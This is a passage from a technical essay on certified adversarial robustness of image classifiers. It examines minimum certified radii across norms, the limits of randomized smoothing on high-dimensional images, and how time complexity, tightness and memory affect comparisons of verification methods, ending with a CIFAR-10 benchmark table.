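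A certified radius may be too small to be useful. If a network has 20 layers and each can stretch distances threefold, its Lipschitz constant L could be as high as 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion. A margin of 5 would then certify a radius of about 1.4 × 10⁻⁹. 32-bit floating-point numbers between 0.5 and 1 are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart, so even the smallest possible change to a pixel value in that range would leave the certified ball.

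IBP also succeeds at a small enough radius. As the ball shrinks, the range of each neuron narrows towards a single value, and the lower bound on the margin approaches m. Exact solvers benefit even more. If no ReLU's input is exactly zero at the original photograph, then within a small enough radius no ReLU switches state and the whole network is linear, so the solver has one problem to solve instead of up to 2ⁿ.

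Here we fix the network first, and the radius can then be as small as the method needs. This is consistent with the proof in *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* that verification is hard in every ball with a positive radius, because that proof fixes the radius before choosing the difficult network.

Without a minimum radius, IBP and an exact solver would tie with randomized smoothing on ImageNet, because each could certify nearly every photograph that its network classified correctly, at radii too small to matter.

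### One step of brightness

Li and colleagues chose 1/255 because it was the smallest radius they had seen in the literature for these image datasets. The choice follows convention in the field, though an appendix to their own survey reports certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a smaller radius, 0.5/255.

In the ℓ∞ norm, 1/255 is also one step of brightness in an 8-bit image, which they do not mention. An ℓ∞ ball of smaller radius around such an image contains no other 8-bit image, so a certificate at that radius would not rule out any attack that someone could save in an 8-bit file. It would still cover the values between brightness levels, which matter if an attacker can feed numbers directly to the network.

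At exactly 1/255, every value can stay the same, rise by one step or fall by one step. An ImageNet photograph then has up to 3¹⁵⁰⁵²⁸ possible versions, which is too many to test, so the certificate has to come from a proof.

### The same number in other norms

The criterion requires a radius ε of at least 1/255 but doesn't specify a norm. In their summary table, Li and colleagues mark which of the ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 norms each method supports, but they give only one dataset for its scale. A method could therefore qualify for its listed scale with a result in any of the three norms.

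An ℓ2 radius of 1/255 lets an attacker change only one value of an 8-bit image by one step. Changing two values by one step each gives a change of length √2/255, which exceeds the radius. The ball around an ImageNet photograph with 150,528 values therefore contains at most 301,056 other 8-bit images, two for each value. The ℓ1 ball of the same radius contains the same images.

A computer could test every 8-bit version of the image in the ℓ2 ball. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) needed 110 seconds to run a network on 100,000 noisy copies of an ImageNet photograph. At that speed, testing all the 8-bit versions would take about five and a half minutes. The test would not cover values between brightness levels, but it would work for any network of that size without a certification method.

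If the attacker spreads an ℓ2 change of 1/255 evenly over all d values, each value changes by only 1/(255√d). To cover the whole ℓ∞ ball of radius 1/255, an ℓ2 certificate has to reach the corners, where every value has changed by 1/255. Each corner is √d/255 from the center in ℓ2 and d/255 in ℓ1. The figures below are calculated from these formulas, not taken from the survey.

| Dataset | Change per value when an ℓ2 change of 1/255 is spread evenly, in steps | ℓ2 radius that covers ℓ∞ 1/255 | ℓ1 radius that covers ℓ∞ 1/255 |
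|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.036 | 0.11 | 3.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.018 | 0.22 | 12.0 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.009 | 0.43 | 48.2 |
| ImageNet | 0.0026 | 1.52 | 590.3 |

Researchers often report ℓ2 robustness on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 36/255. This is 36 times the minimum, but converted to ℓ∞ it guarantees only 0.65 of a step. On Tiny ImageNet it would guarantee 0.32 of a step. The conversion matters for methods that bound the Lipschitz constant of an ordinary network, because Li and colleagues found that these methods could certify nontrivial robustness only in ℓ2.

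The gap is widest in ℓ1. In *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020) certified 39% of ImageNet images at an ℓ1 radius of 4.0. That radius is more than a thousand times the minimum of 1/255, but it would have to be about 148 times larger to cover the ℓ∞ ball of radius 1/255.

An ℓ∞ certificate at radius 1/255 also covers the ℓ1 and ℓ2 balls of the same radius, because both lie inside the ℓ∞ ball. But an ℓ2 certificate at radius 1.52 protects against some changes that the ℓ∞ certificate does not, such as turning two values from black to white. Neither certificate is stronger in every respect. If the criterion uses one number for all norms, though, requiring 1/255 in ℓ∞ is the strictest reading.

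### How smoothing certifies an ℓ2 radius

Randomized smoothing shows the effect of the norm most clearly, because its certificate starts in ℓ2 and has a simple formula. Cohen and colleagues add Gaussian noise to the image, drawing a separate random number for each value from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Let p be the share of noisy copies that the network assigns to the winning class, A. If p is more than half, the vote is certain to stay the same within the ℓ2 radius

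R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

A share p of a bell curve lies below the point Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations above its mean. Φ⁻¹(p) is 0 when p is 0.5, about 1.28 when p is 0.9 and about 2.33 when p is 0.99. The general formula, R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)), also uses the runner-up's share, q. In practice Cohen and colleagues assume that the runner-up takes all the remaining votes, so q = 1 − p and the formula simplifies to R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

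To see why the formula holds, suppose an attacker moves the image by δ. The cloud of noisy copies moves with it, which may change class A's share of the vote. The certificate uses only the network's vote share, so it must hold for every network that would give A the share p at the original image. Cohen and colleagues showed that the worst of these networks has a flat boundary perpendicular to δ, with A on one side and all the other classes on the side the cloud moves toward.

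For this worst network, only one direction matters. Along it, the noise is an ordinary bell curve, and the boundary starts Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations away from the image. Moving by a distance ‖δ‖₂ uses up ‖δ‖₂/σ of them, so A's share falls to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ)

where Φ turns a number of standard deviations back into a share. The result stays above one half exactly when ‖δ‖₂ is less than σ Φ⁻¹(p).

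*Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) derives the same radius by treating the smoothed classifier as a function with a known Lipschitz constant. Φ⁻¹(p) serves as the margin and changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance, so dividing it by 1/σ gives R. The same method gives radii too small to be useful for ordinary networks, but it gives useful ones here because the noise keeps the Lipschitz constant small.

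The formula for the ℓ2 radius R does not include the input dimension d, but converting R to an ℓ∞ radius does. A cube fits inside a ball only if its corners do, so the ℓ∞ radius is R/√d. Cohen and colleagues proved that for every perturbation with ℓ2 length greater than R, some network with the same vote shares would change its prediction. R/√d is therefore the largest ℓ∞ radius that can be certified using Gaussian noise and the vote shares alone.

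### One certificate on two datasets

If the noise is σ = 0.5 and the winning class gets 99% of the votes, the certified ℓ2 radius is 0.5 × 2.33 = 1.16 on any dataset. Cohen and colleagues explain that a radius of 1.0 would allow an attacker to change one pixel value by 255 steps, a hundred by 25 steps or a thousand by 8.

On CIFAR-10, dividing the ℓ2 radius of 1.16 by √3,072 gives an ℓ∞ radius of 5.34/255, well above the 1/255 minimum. On ImageNet, dividing it by √150,528 gives 0.76/255, which is below the minimum. The input dimension is 49 times larger, so the ℓ∞ radius is exactly seven times smaller.

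A larger share of the vote gives a larger certified radius. With noise of σ = 0.5, the top class needs about 99.88% of the votes to certify an ImageNet photograph at 1/255 in ℓ∞. With σ = 1, about 93.6% is enough, but stronger noise makes the photographs harder to recognise. The ImageNet classifiers that Cohen and colleagues trained were correct on 67% of images at σ = 0.25, 57% at σ = 0.5 and 44% at σ = 1.

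Weaker noise lowers the largest radius the method can certify. Even if the network assigns all 100,000 noisy copies to the same class, the method can only put p at about 0.99993 or higher, with a 0.1% chance of error. This limits the certified radius to about 3.8σ. At σ = 0.25 the limit is 0.95, below the 1.52 that ImageNet needs, so no ImageNet photograph can pass in ℓ∞, however good the network is. To pass at this noise level, a single image would need about 12 billion noisy copies, all assigned to the same class. On CIFAR-10 the required radius is 0.22, so the same noise is more than enough.

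### Three proofs about high dimensions

A change of one step in every value can matter even though noise with a standard deviation of 127 steps hides it in any single value. A classifier can add all the values together, flipping signs where necessary so that every change pushes the total in the same direction. The changes then add up to d/255. The noise is independent in each value, so it partly cancels, and its total has a standard deviation of only 0.5√d.

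On CIFAR-10, the attacker's changes add up to 12 and the summed noise has a standard deviation of 28, a shift of 0.43 standard deviations. In the worst case, a class with 99% of the votes drops to 97%. On ImageNet, the changes add up to 590 and the summed noise has a standard deviation of 194, a shift of 3.04 standard deviations, so a class with 99% of the votes could drop to 24%. Real networks may not be this sensitive to the sum, but we can't rule that out from vote shares alone.

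A different kind of noise might have avoided the problem. Three papers from 2020 gave reasons to doubt it, each under different assumptions.

*Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) shows that if noise is drawn independently from the same distribution for every value, such as Gaussian noise, the largest certifiable radius in ℓp norms with p above 2 falls at least as fast as 1/d^(1/2 − 1/p). In ℓ∞, where 1/p is zero, this is 1/√d, the same rate as converting an ℓ2 certificate. Gaussian noise therefore scales with dimension about as well as any noise of this type.

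Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, allowed any noise distribution, provided that it gives robustness for every possible base classifier. They asked how strong the noise has to be. Let g be the gap between the scores of the top two classes. For p above 2, the average squared noise in 99% of the pixels must be at least on the order of

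d^(1 − 2/p) ε² (1 − g)/g²

In ℓ∞ the first factor is d, so the typical size of the noise must grow with √d. Blum and colleagues conclude that the noise will eventually drown out the useful information, because pixel values have a limited range. For a class with 99% of the votes, certifying an ℓ∞ radius of 1/255 with Gaussian smoothing requires σ = 0.09 on CIFAR-10 and 0.65 on ImageNet. A radius of 8/255, common in tests on CIFAR-10, would require a σ of about 5.2 on ImageNet, more than five times the difference between black and white.

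Yang and colleagues proved a limit on certified accuracy itself. They assumed only that the method uses nothing but the probabilities of the labels under random noise. The noise can have any distribution and can even change from one input to the next. When d is large, no such method can achieve nontrivial certified accuracy at an ℓp radius on the order of

min(1, d^(1/p − 1/2))

or more. In ℓ∞ this is again 1/√d. In ℓ1 and ℓ2 the expression equals 1 at every dimension, so this limit does not tighten as images grow. Yang and colleagues consider their result more general than the other two, since it covers all smoothing distributions and directly limits accuracy, whereas Blum and colleagues show only that the noise must be large.

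All three results describe how quickly the achievable radius falls as images grow. Because they leave out constant factors, they don't establish whether 1/255 is achievable for images with 150,528 values.

### Larger images can tolerate more noise

However, a classifier for larger images might be able to use stronger noise and so certify a larger ℓ2 radius. When Cohen and colleagues added the same noise (σ = 0.5) to a photograph of a hummingbird at 56 × 56 and 224 × 224 pixels, the bird was easy to recognise only in the larger version.

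They proved in a simple case that the certified ℓ2 radius can grow with image resolution. To adapt a smoothed classifier from k × k images to 2k × 2k images, they average each 2 × 2 block of the noisy image and pass the smaller image to the original network. Averaging four independent noise values halves their standard deviation, so the noise level σ on the large image can double while the network receives the same level of noise as before. The vote shares stay the same, and the certified ℓ2 radius doubles because it is proportional to σ.

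Doubling the side also multiplies d by four and √d by two, so the certified ℓ∞ radius, R/√d, is unchanged. The same is true of the enlarged MNIST digits from the discussion of input dimension. They contain 192 copies of each original pixel, so the noise and the ℓ2 radius can both grow by √192, or about 13.9, while the ℓ∞ radius stays the same.

This is consistent with Blum and colleagues' proof that stronger noise is needed. The noise here does grow with √d, but averaging recovers the information. Yang and colleagues' limit on accuracy can't apply to every collection of images, since enlarged images keep a fixed certified ℓ∞ radius at any dimension. The pessimistic conclusions hold only for images in which the extra pixels carry information that the classifier cannot recover by averaging.

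Certified accuracies from Cohen and colleagues suggest that real photographs fall somewhere between the two cases. At an ℓ2 radius of 1.5, they certified 29% of ImageNet images but only 14% of CIFAR-10 images, even though ImageNet has a hundred times as many classes. At an ℓ∞ radius of 1/255, the order reverses. Certifying that ℓ∞ radius requires an ℓ2 radius of 1.52 on ImageNet, where certified accuracy stays at about 29%, but only 0.22 on CIFAR-10, where they certified 61% at 0.25.

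Another comparison holds certified accuracy fixed. On CIFAR-10 it fell from 32% at a radius of 0.75 to 22% at 1.0, so by interpolation it would be about 29% near 0.8. The ImageNet classifier had the same accuracy at nearly twice that radius. Fully compensating for the larger dimension would have required seven times the radius. The comparison is rough because the classes differ, and it probably understates the benefit of resolution, but much of the √d loss seems to remain.

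### Attempts to get round the limits

The proof by Yang and colleagues assumes that a method uses only vote shares under random noise, so one response is to collect more information. Some methods also estimate how quickly the vote share changes as the image moves. Li and colleagues report that this improved ℓ1 certificates noticeably but ℓ2 and ℓ∞ certificates only slightly.

They themselves tested another approach, double sampling, which measures the vote under two noise distributions of different strengths. This rules out some of the worst-case networks that would fit either measurement alone. They split the usual 100,000 samples equally between the two distributions. On MNIST, at an ℓ∞ radius of 12/255, certified accuracy rose from 50.7% to 60.0% for a network trained on noisy images. On CIFAR-10, at 5/255, it rose from 25.2% to 28.1% for a network trained to give consistent answers under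 noise.

At the minimum radius of 1/255, however, the CIFAR-10 results barely changed. One network went from 45.3% to 45.6%, and the other stayed at 45.5%. Extra information helps most at radii close to the largest the standard certificate can certify, and on ImageNet 1/255 is much closer to that limit. The experiment covered only MNIST and CIFAR-10, so it does not show how large the gain would be on ImageNet.

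Other researchers reduce the dimension before adding noise. *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness* (2023) describes smoothing in a low-dimensional space, after removing features that carry little statistical information but that an attacker could exploit. Like averaging blocks of pixels, this helps if an image can be classified from far fewer numbers than it contains. The same paper notes that varying the noise from input to input, or using different amounts in different directions, has not overcome the problem of dimension.

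*Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) raises a further worry, that even the ℓ2 radius shrinks as d grows. It relies on a bound by Wu and colleagues (2021) for continuous noise that is symmetric around zero. The radius is less than

(5/√d) Ψ⁻¹(p / (1 − 5 × 10⁻⁷))

where Ψ⁻¹ of a share is the radius of the ℓ2 ball that contains that share of the noise. The factor 1/√d looks discouraging, but the other factor usually grows. Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each value has a total length close to σ√d, so the two square roots cancel and the limit is about 5σ at any dimension. That is only slightly above the 3.8σ that 100,000 samples allow. The bound shrinks with dimension only if the noise in each value gets weaker as the image grows.

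### Is smoothing trivial against ℓ∞ on ImageNet?

Li and colleagues appear to contradict themselves on this point. When they introduce their comparison of methods, they state that smoothing cannot yet provide nontrivial verification against ℓ∞ attacks on ImageNet. But their table of the best published results lists certified accuracies of 38.2% and 28.6% on ImageNet at an ℓ∞ radius of 1/255, and their text repeats the higher figure as "around 38%".

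They credit 38.2% to Salman and colleagues and 28.6% to Cohen and colleagues. Both figures closely match ℓ2 results. An ℓ∞ radius of 1/255 requires an ℓ2 radius of 1.52, and at 1.5 Salman and colleagues certified 38% of images and Cohen and colleagues 29%. Neither figure is trivial in the ordinary sense of certifying almost nothing, since random guessing among 1,000 classes would be right 0.1% of the time.

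Both teams used the same certificate, so the gap between their results came from training. Cohen and colleagues trained their network on noisy images. Salman and colleagues searched for alterations that would fool the smoothed classifier, then trained on the altered images with noise added. This made the network's votes more consistent near each image, which raised p and therefore the certified radius.

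The negative statement makes more sense for larger radii. At 2/255, an ImageNet certificate requires an ℓ2 radius of 3.04. Salman and colleagues certified 17% of images at 3.5, so at least 17% pass at 2/255. At 8/255, the required radius is 12.2, and with 100,000 samples the noise would need a standard deviation of at least 3.2, more than three times the full range of brightness. Elsewhere in the survey, Li and colleagues say more mildly that smoothing does not give certificates "tight enough" against ℓ∞ attacks on ImageNet, which fits the evidence better.

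The 38.2% figure matters more for the criterion than the label does. Smoothing qualifies for ImageNet even if the minimum of 1/255 applies in ℓ∞, the strictest of the three norms. Under the published wording, an ℓ2 result at 1/255 would also have qualified, although that radius is about 388 times smaller than the ℓ2 radius needed to guarantee 1/255 in ℓ∞.

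## What does time complexity leave out when methods are compared?

For each kind of method, Li and colleagues give the time complexity, a formula for how the number of computing steps grows with the size of the network. These formulas leave out the tightness of the bounds, the network's weights, the perturbation radius and the memory a method needs. Li and colleagues also list the largest dataset each kind of method scales to, and the two measures often rank methods differently. Randomized smoothing is the only family they credit with ImageNet, yet on a network 1,000 neurons wide it needs about a hundred times as many steps as the linear relaxations they credit with Tiny ImageNet.

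### Where the formulas come from

The formulas describe a network with l layers of w neurons each, where every neuron takes input from every neuron in the previous layer. O(lw²) means that the number of steps grows at most in proportion to lw², ignoring constant factors.

An ordinary prediction takes O(lw²) time in a network with l layers of w neurons each. Each neuron multiplies w incoming values by w weights and adds the results, so a layer takes about w² multiplications and l layers take about lw².

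IBP belongs to the same class. Let a and b be the lists of lower and upper bounds for one layer. Split the next layer's weight matrix W into W⁺, which keeps the positive weights, and W⁻, which keeps the negative ones. Leaving aside the constant that each neuron adds, the new bounds are

lower = W⁺a + W⁻b
upper = W⁺b + W⁻a

This takes four matrix-vector products, each with w² multiplications. The total is 4lw², and big-O notation drops the 4.

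The operator-norm bound, the simple Lipschitz bound from the first section, requires the largest stretching factor of each layer. To find each factor, a program repeatedly multiplies a trial vector by the layer's weight matrix until the vector settles on the direction that the layer stretches most. Each multiplication takes w² steps, so this method is also O(lw²).

Polyhedral methods such as CROWN bound each neuron by a linear function of the inputs instead of a single number. On the two-input network from the first section, at ε = 0.15, h₁ is always positive and therefore equals x₁ + x₂ exactly. The input to h₂ lies between −0.1 and 0.5, so the upper edge of the triangle gives h₂ ≤ (5/6)(x₁ − x₂ + 0.1). Substituting both into the margin, h₁ − h₂ − 0.2, gives

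margin ≥ (1/6)x₁ + (11/6)x₂ − 0.283

The right-hand side is smallest at x₁ = 0.35 and x₂ = 0.15, where it equals 0.05. IBP gave only −0.2 because it does not account for both neurons depending on the same two inputs.

Tracking this takes more computation because every neuron now needs one coefficient for each input. With about w inputs, a layer's coefficients form a w × w matrix. Passing it through the next layer means multiplying two w × w matrices, which takes w³ multiplications, so the total for l layers is O(lw³). Li and colleagues also put zonotope and duality-based methods, which compute similar linear bounds in other ways, in this class, along with methods that bound the curvature of the scores.

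Randomized smoothing makes S ordinary predictions, one for each noisy copy of the input, so it takes O(Slw²) time. Counting the votes and computing the radius add almost no time.

All four kinds of complete method in the survey, including Reluplex and branch and bound, have a worst-case time complexity of O(2^(lw)) because each ReLU doubles the number of cases.

Li and colleagues give the time complexity of linear and semidefinite programming only as "poly(l, w)", meaning a polynomial that grows faster than lw³. Multi-neuron relaxations range from O(lw³) to O(2^(lw)) because the tightest description of several neurons together can need exponentially many constraints, and the user decides how many to keep.

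### One network under every formula

Suppose a network has 10 layers of 1,000 neurons and smoothing uses 100,000 noisy copies. The last column gives the largest dataset that Li and colleagues listed in 2022.

| Method | Time complexity | Steps for this network | Largest dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP, Lipschitz bounds | O(lw²) | 10⁷ | Tiny ImageNet |
| Polyhedral, zonotope and duality-based bounds | O(lw³) | 10¹⁰ | Tiny ImageNet |
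| Curvature bounds | O(lw³) | 10¹⁰ | CIFAR-10 |
| Randomized smoothing | O(Slw²) | 10¹² | ImageNet |
| Linear and semidefinite programming | poly(l, w) | more than 10¹⁰ | CIFAR-10 |
| Multi-neuron relaxations | O(lw³) to O(2^(lw)) | 10¹⁰ to 10³⁰¹⁰ | CIFAR-10 |
| Complete methods | O(2^(lw)) | about 10³⁰¹⁰ | MNIST or CIFAR-10 |

At a trillion steps per second, a computer would need 10 microseconds for IBP, 10 milliseconds for polyhedral bounds and one second for smoothing, but no computer could finish 10³⁰¹⁰ steps.

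Smoothing would rank below IBP and polyhedral bounds by time complexity, but it ranks above both by the dataset criterion. It takes S/w times as much computation as polyhedral bounds, so it is slower whenever S is larger than w. On this network the ratio is 100.

The comparison can reverse for very wide networks. A layer with sixteen filters at every pixel of an ImageNet photograph has 802,816 neurons. At that width, according to the formulas, polyhedral bounds take eight times as much computation as smoothing with 100,000 samples, so complexity does explain part of smoothing's success on ImageNet.

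But the formulas describe such a layer poorly, because each convolutional neuron takes input from only part of the previous layer. With 3 × 3 filters and 16 channels, each neuron has 144 inputs, so the layer needs about 116 million multiplications, while w² would be 640 billion.

The input dimension d does not appear in the formulas unless w is taken to include the input. If the first layer of the example network took 150,528 pixel values instead of 1,000, that layer alone would need 150 million multiplications, 15 times as many as the formula gives for the whole network.

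*Efficient Certification of Spatial Robustness* (2020), which studies geometric distortions of images, reports that its method took 5.03 seconds on average to compute linear bounds for a CIFAR-10 image and 236 seconds for an ImageNet image. The time grew 47-fold, nearly in proportion to the number of inputs, which grew 49-fold.

### Exponential methods that finish and polynomial ones that don't

The exponent lw is the total number of ReLUs in the network, but many of them never need to be split into cases. If a neuron's input keeps the same sign throughout the perturbation ball, the neuron is linear there and has only one case. Only undecided neurons, whose input can take either sign, have two. In the toy network, only h₂ was undecided. If only 20 of the 10,000 neurons in the larger example were undecided, there would be at most about a million cases.

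The number of undecided neurons depends on the weights and the perturbation radius, neither of which is in the formula. Results in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) show both effects. The researchers ran an exact mixed-integer solver on MNIST classifiers with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, and stopped it after an hour per image. All of these networks have the same worst case, 2²⁰⁰ or about 10⁶⁰ combinations. The share of images left undecided is the difference between the paper's upper and lower bounds on the error rate.

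| Training | ℓ∞ radius | Images still undecided after an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.02 | 3.3% |
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 28.2% |
| Ordinary | 0.05 | 40.7% |
| Against attacks | 0.1 | 18.1% |
| Certified | 0.1 | 0% |
| Certified | 0.4 | 0% |

The three rows for ordinary training describe a single network, so only the radius changed. Raising it from 0.02 to 0.05 increased the undecided share from about one image in thirty to two in five. At a radius of 0.1, the two robustly trained networks differ only in their weights, yet the solver finished every image for only one of them. The network with certified training was slightly less accurate, with a clean error of 4.1% against 3.3%. At a radius of 0.4, the loss of accuracy was much larger, with a clean error of 68%.

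The spread within the exponential class is even wider across tools. Salman and colleagues note that Reluplex can take several hours to find the smallest harmful alteration for a network with 300 neurons. Li and colleagues estimate, as cited in the first section, that branch and bound, which has the same complexity formula, can handle about 100,000 neurons within minutes after certified training. For a network of that size, 2^(lw) has more than 30,000 digits.

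Linear programming has polynomial complexity, but Li and colleagues report that its most thorough version takes several hours to several days to verify one image on a typical CIFAR-10 network. It takes this long because the triangle around each ReLU depends on the lower and upper bounds of its input, and this version solves separate linear programs to find those bounds for every neuron. Salman and colleagues estimate that a network with 10,000 neurons needs roughly 10,000 programs per MNIST image, at about 10 seconds each, or 28 hours in total. Their experiments used a cluster of 1,000 machines and took more than 22 years of processor time.

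Linear programming isn't always this slow. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) reports average times between 23 seconds and 47 minutes per image on seven networks, with 38 seconds for the only CIFAR-10 network. "Hours to days" therefore describes the thorough version on fairly large networks, but the label "poly(l, w)" applies to both that version and the 38-second one.

Timings on a single large network give a fairer comparison of the classes. *Efficient Certification of Spatial Robustness* reports them for a CIFAR-10 network with 108,000 neurons, produced by certified training. DeepPoly, a polyhedral method, took 77 seconds per image. Mixed-integer programming, which is exponential in the worst case, took 446 seconds, about six times as long. When the distortions were restricted to smoother ones, the times rose to 394 and 1,168 seconds. The network's depth and width can't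 explain this increase, because the network was the same.

Training can also change the running times of two methods in opposite directions. Certified training made the exact solver faster, but Salman and colleagues found that individual linear programs took longer on robustly trained networks than on ordinary networks. They suggest this is because their linear programming code, unlike the exact solver's, did not take advantage of neurons already decided.

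### Finishing without proving anything

Time complexity leaves out how tight a method's bounds are, as IBP on ImageNet shows most clearly. IBP needs only about four times the computation of an ordinary prediction, but its bounds on ImageNet were still trivial when Li and colleagues reviewed the field in 2022.

As a rough example, suppose that each neuron has 1,000 incoming weights of size 0.03, half of them positive and half negative. In an ordinary prediction, positive and negative contributions mostly cancel, and the values in the network stay around 1. Interval widths add up instead, because IBP assumes the worst case for every incoming value at once. Each layer therefore multiplies the width by 1,000 × 0.03 = 30. At a radius of 1/255, the range grows from about 0.008 for each pixel to 0.24 for a neuron after one layer, 7 after two and 212 after three. ReLUs slow this growth by cutting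 off the negative part of each range, but in a deep network the ranges soon become far wider than the values they bound.

The same build-up affects other incomplete methods to a lesser degree. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), a survey of formal verification, describes precision loss that accumulates layer by layer, so a verifier can finish quickly and still fail to certify a robust network. According to the time complexity formulas, doubling the depth only doubles the running time of IBP or a polyhedral bound, but the effect on tightness is much worse. Li and colleagues judged in 2022 that linear relaxations could not certify nontrivial robustness for networks with more than about ten layers.

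Smoothing avoids this problem because it uses only the final votes and doesn't track ranges through the layers. A deeper network therefore takes more compute per vote but doesn't loosen the certificate.

Spending more computation on a relaxation doesn't always help much. Salman and colleagues compared three versions of the same relaxation on a small convolutional MNIST network trained against attacks, averaging the certified ℓ∞ radius over ten images. The fastest version uses formulas and no solver, and it certified a radius of 0.073. The second, which solves linear programs only for the final comparison with the nine wrong classes, certified 0.077. The third solves thousands of linear programs and certified 0.086. That is 17% more than the fastest version, but only just over half of 0.155, the average radius at which an attack succeeded.

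They also proved that no method that relaxes each ReLU separately can do better than the thorough version. Multi-neuron relaxations aren't subject to that limit, so they can do better, sometimes in less time. FastC2V, a method in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, adds only some of the extra constraints. It was faster than linear programming on all seven networks and certified more images on six of them. On a network with six layers of 200 neurons, FastC2V certified 477 images at 25 seconds each, and linear programming certified 344 at 218 seconds each.

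### Memory, and a faster solver that did not reach larger images

A method can also fail by running out of memory, which time complexity doesn't measure. To bound the 802,816-neuron layer described above, a polyhedral method that stored its full table of coefficients would need one row per neuron and one column per pixel value, or 121 billion entries. Each table would take about 480 gigabytes in standard 32-bit precision, and the method needs two, one for the lower bounds and one for the upper bounds. Programs can avoid much of this memory use by exploiting the structure of convolutions or processing a few neurons at a time. Smoothing needs no more memory than ordinary prediction.

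Memory was the main obstacle for semidefinite programming. Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues (2020) explain in *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming* that standard solvers need time proportional to n⁶ and memory proportional to n⁴ for a network with n neurons. With 10,000 neurons, the memory needed is about 10 petabytes.

Their own solver works on the dual problem, in which any permitted set of multipliers gives a valid bound, so it can improve the multipliers step by step and stop at any time. Each step needs the eigenvector for the smallest eigenvalue of a very large matrix. An iterative method can find this eigenvector using only products of the matrix with vectors, which the solver computes by running calculations forwards and backwards through the network. The solver never has to store the matrix, so its memory use grows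 only in proportion to n. Each step takes about as much computation as a fixed number of passes through the network.

The new solver greatly improved on linear programming for networks without certified training. On a convolutional MNIST network at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1, it raised certified accuracy from 0.4% to 87.8%. It took at most about 15 minutes per problem on networks with roughly 1,000 neurons, and 3 hours on convolutional networks with 10,000 to 20,000 neurons.

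These times are shorter than the several hours to a day that Li and colleagues give for specialised solvers on about a thousand neurons. If each problem compares the true class with only one other class, an MNIST or CIFAR-10 image requires nine problems. Fifteen minutes per problem then becomes more than two hours per image, which is closer to Li and colleagues' figure.

The method needed less computation, but it still was not extended to larger images. Dathathri and colleagues say their solver could in principle scale to extremely large networks, but its bounds become loose in practice. On a CIFAR-10 network with about 10,000 neurons, at a radius of 2/255, it certified 39.6% of images, while 53.0% were still correctly classified under attack, a gap of 13 percentage points. On a network with about 20,000 neurons, the figures were 32.8% and 64.0%, a gap of 31 points. The two networks were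 trained somewhat differently, so size may not explain the whole difference, but the gap kept widening in preliminary tests on larger networks.

*SDP-CROWN* (2025) combines the two approaches for ℓ2 perturbations, using semidefinite programming to tighten the linear bounds that a polyhedral method passes through the network. It handled networks with 65,000 neurons, which were too large for traditional linear and semidefinite programming.

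### Seventeen methods on the same CIFAR-10 networks

Comparisons between papers mix different networks, radii and computers, but the CIFAR-10 benchmark by Li and colleagues holds these fixed. The benchmark is now mainly of historical interest because newer verifiers are much faster, but it is a good test of what the time complexity formulas predict.

Three of the seven designs are fully connected (FC) and four are convolutional (Conv). They range from 50 neurons in FC-A to about 200,000 in Conv-D. The certified training used CROWN-IBP, which combines IBP with CROWN. The time limit was only 60 seconds per image because, even at that limit, testing one method on fourteen networks with 100 images each could take about a day. The computer had 24 processor cores and one graphics card.

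Each cell gives the percentage of images certified at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, first for the network trained against attacks and then for the one with certified training.

| Method | Complexity | FC-A | FC-B | FC-C | Conv-A | Conv-B | Conv-C | Conv-D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed-integer solver | 2^(lw) | 19 / 27 | 1 / 25 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 34 | 0 / 36 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| AI² (branch and bound) | 2^(lw) | 19 / 27 | 7 / 23 | 0 / 22 | 8 / 34 | 0 / 20 | 0 / 14 | 0 / 0 |
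| Linear programming | poly | 15 / 27 | 6 / 25 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Two semidefinite methods | poly | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| k-ReLU (multi-neuron) | lw³ to 2^(lw) | 15 / 27 | 2 / 23 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 32 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| CROWN | lw³ | 15 / 27 | 6 / 20 | 0 / 22 | 8 / 33 | 1 / 20 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| DeepPoly | lw³ | 15 / 27 | 6 / 20 | 0 / 22 | 8 / 33 | 1 / 20 | 0 / 7 | 0 / 0 |
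| CNN-Cert | lw³ | 15 / 27 | 5 / 20 | 0 / 0 | 7 / 33 | 0 / 20 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Fast-Lin | lw³ | 15 / 25 | 4 / 18 | 0 / 19 | 3 / 26 | 0 / 15 | 0 / 7 | 0 / 0 |
| WK (duality-based) | lw³ | 15 / 25 | 4 / 18 | 0 / 19 | 3 / 26 | 0 / 15 | 0 / 7 | 0 / 5 |
| CROWN-IBP | lw³ | 9 / 27 | 0 / 22 | 0 / 28 | 0 / 34 | 0 / 31 | 0 / 32 | 0 / 25 |
| RefineZono | lw³ | 0 / 27 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
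| IBP | lw² | 0 / 27 | 0 / 25 | 0 / 30 | 0 / 34 | 0 / 35 | 0 / 38 | 0 / 28 |
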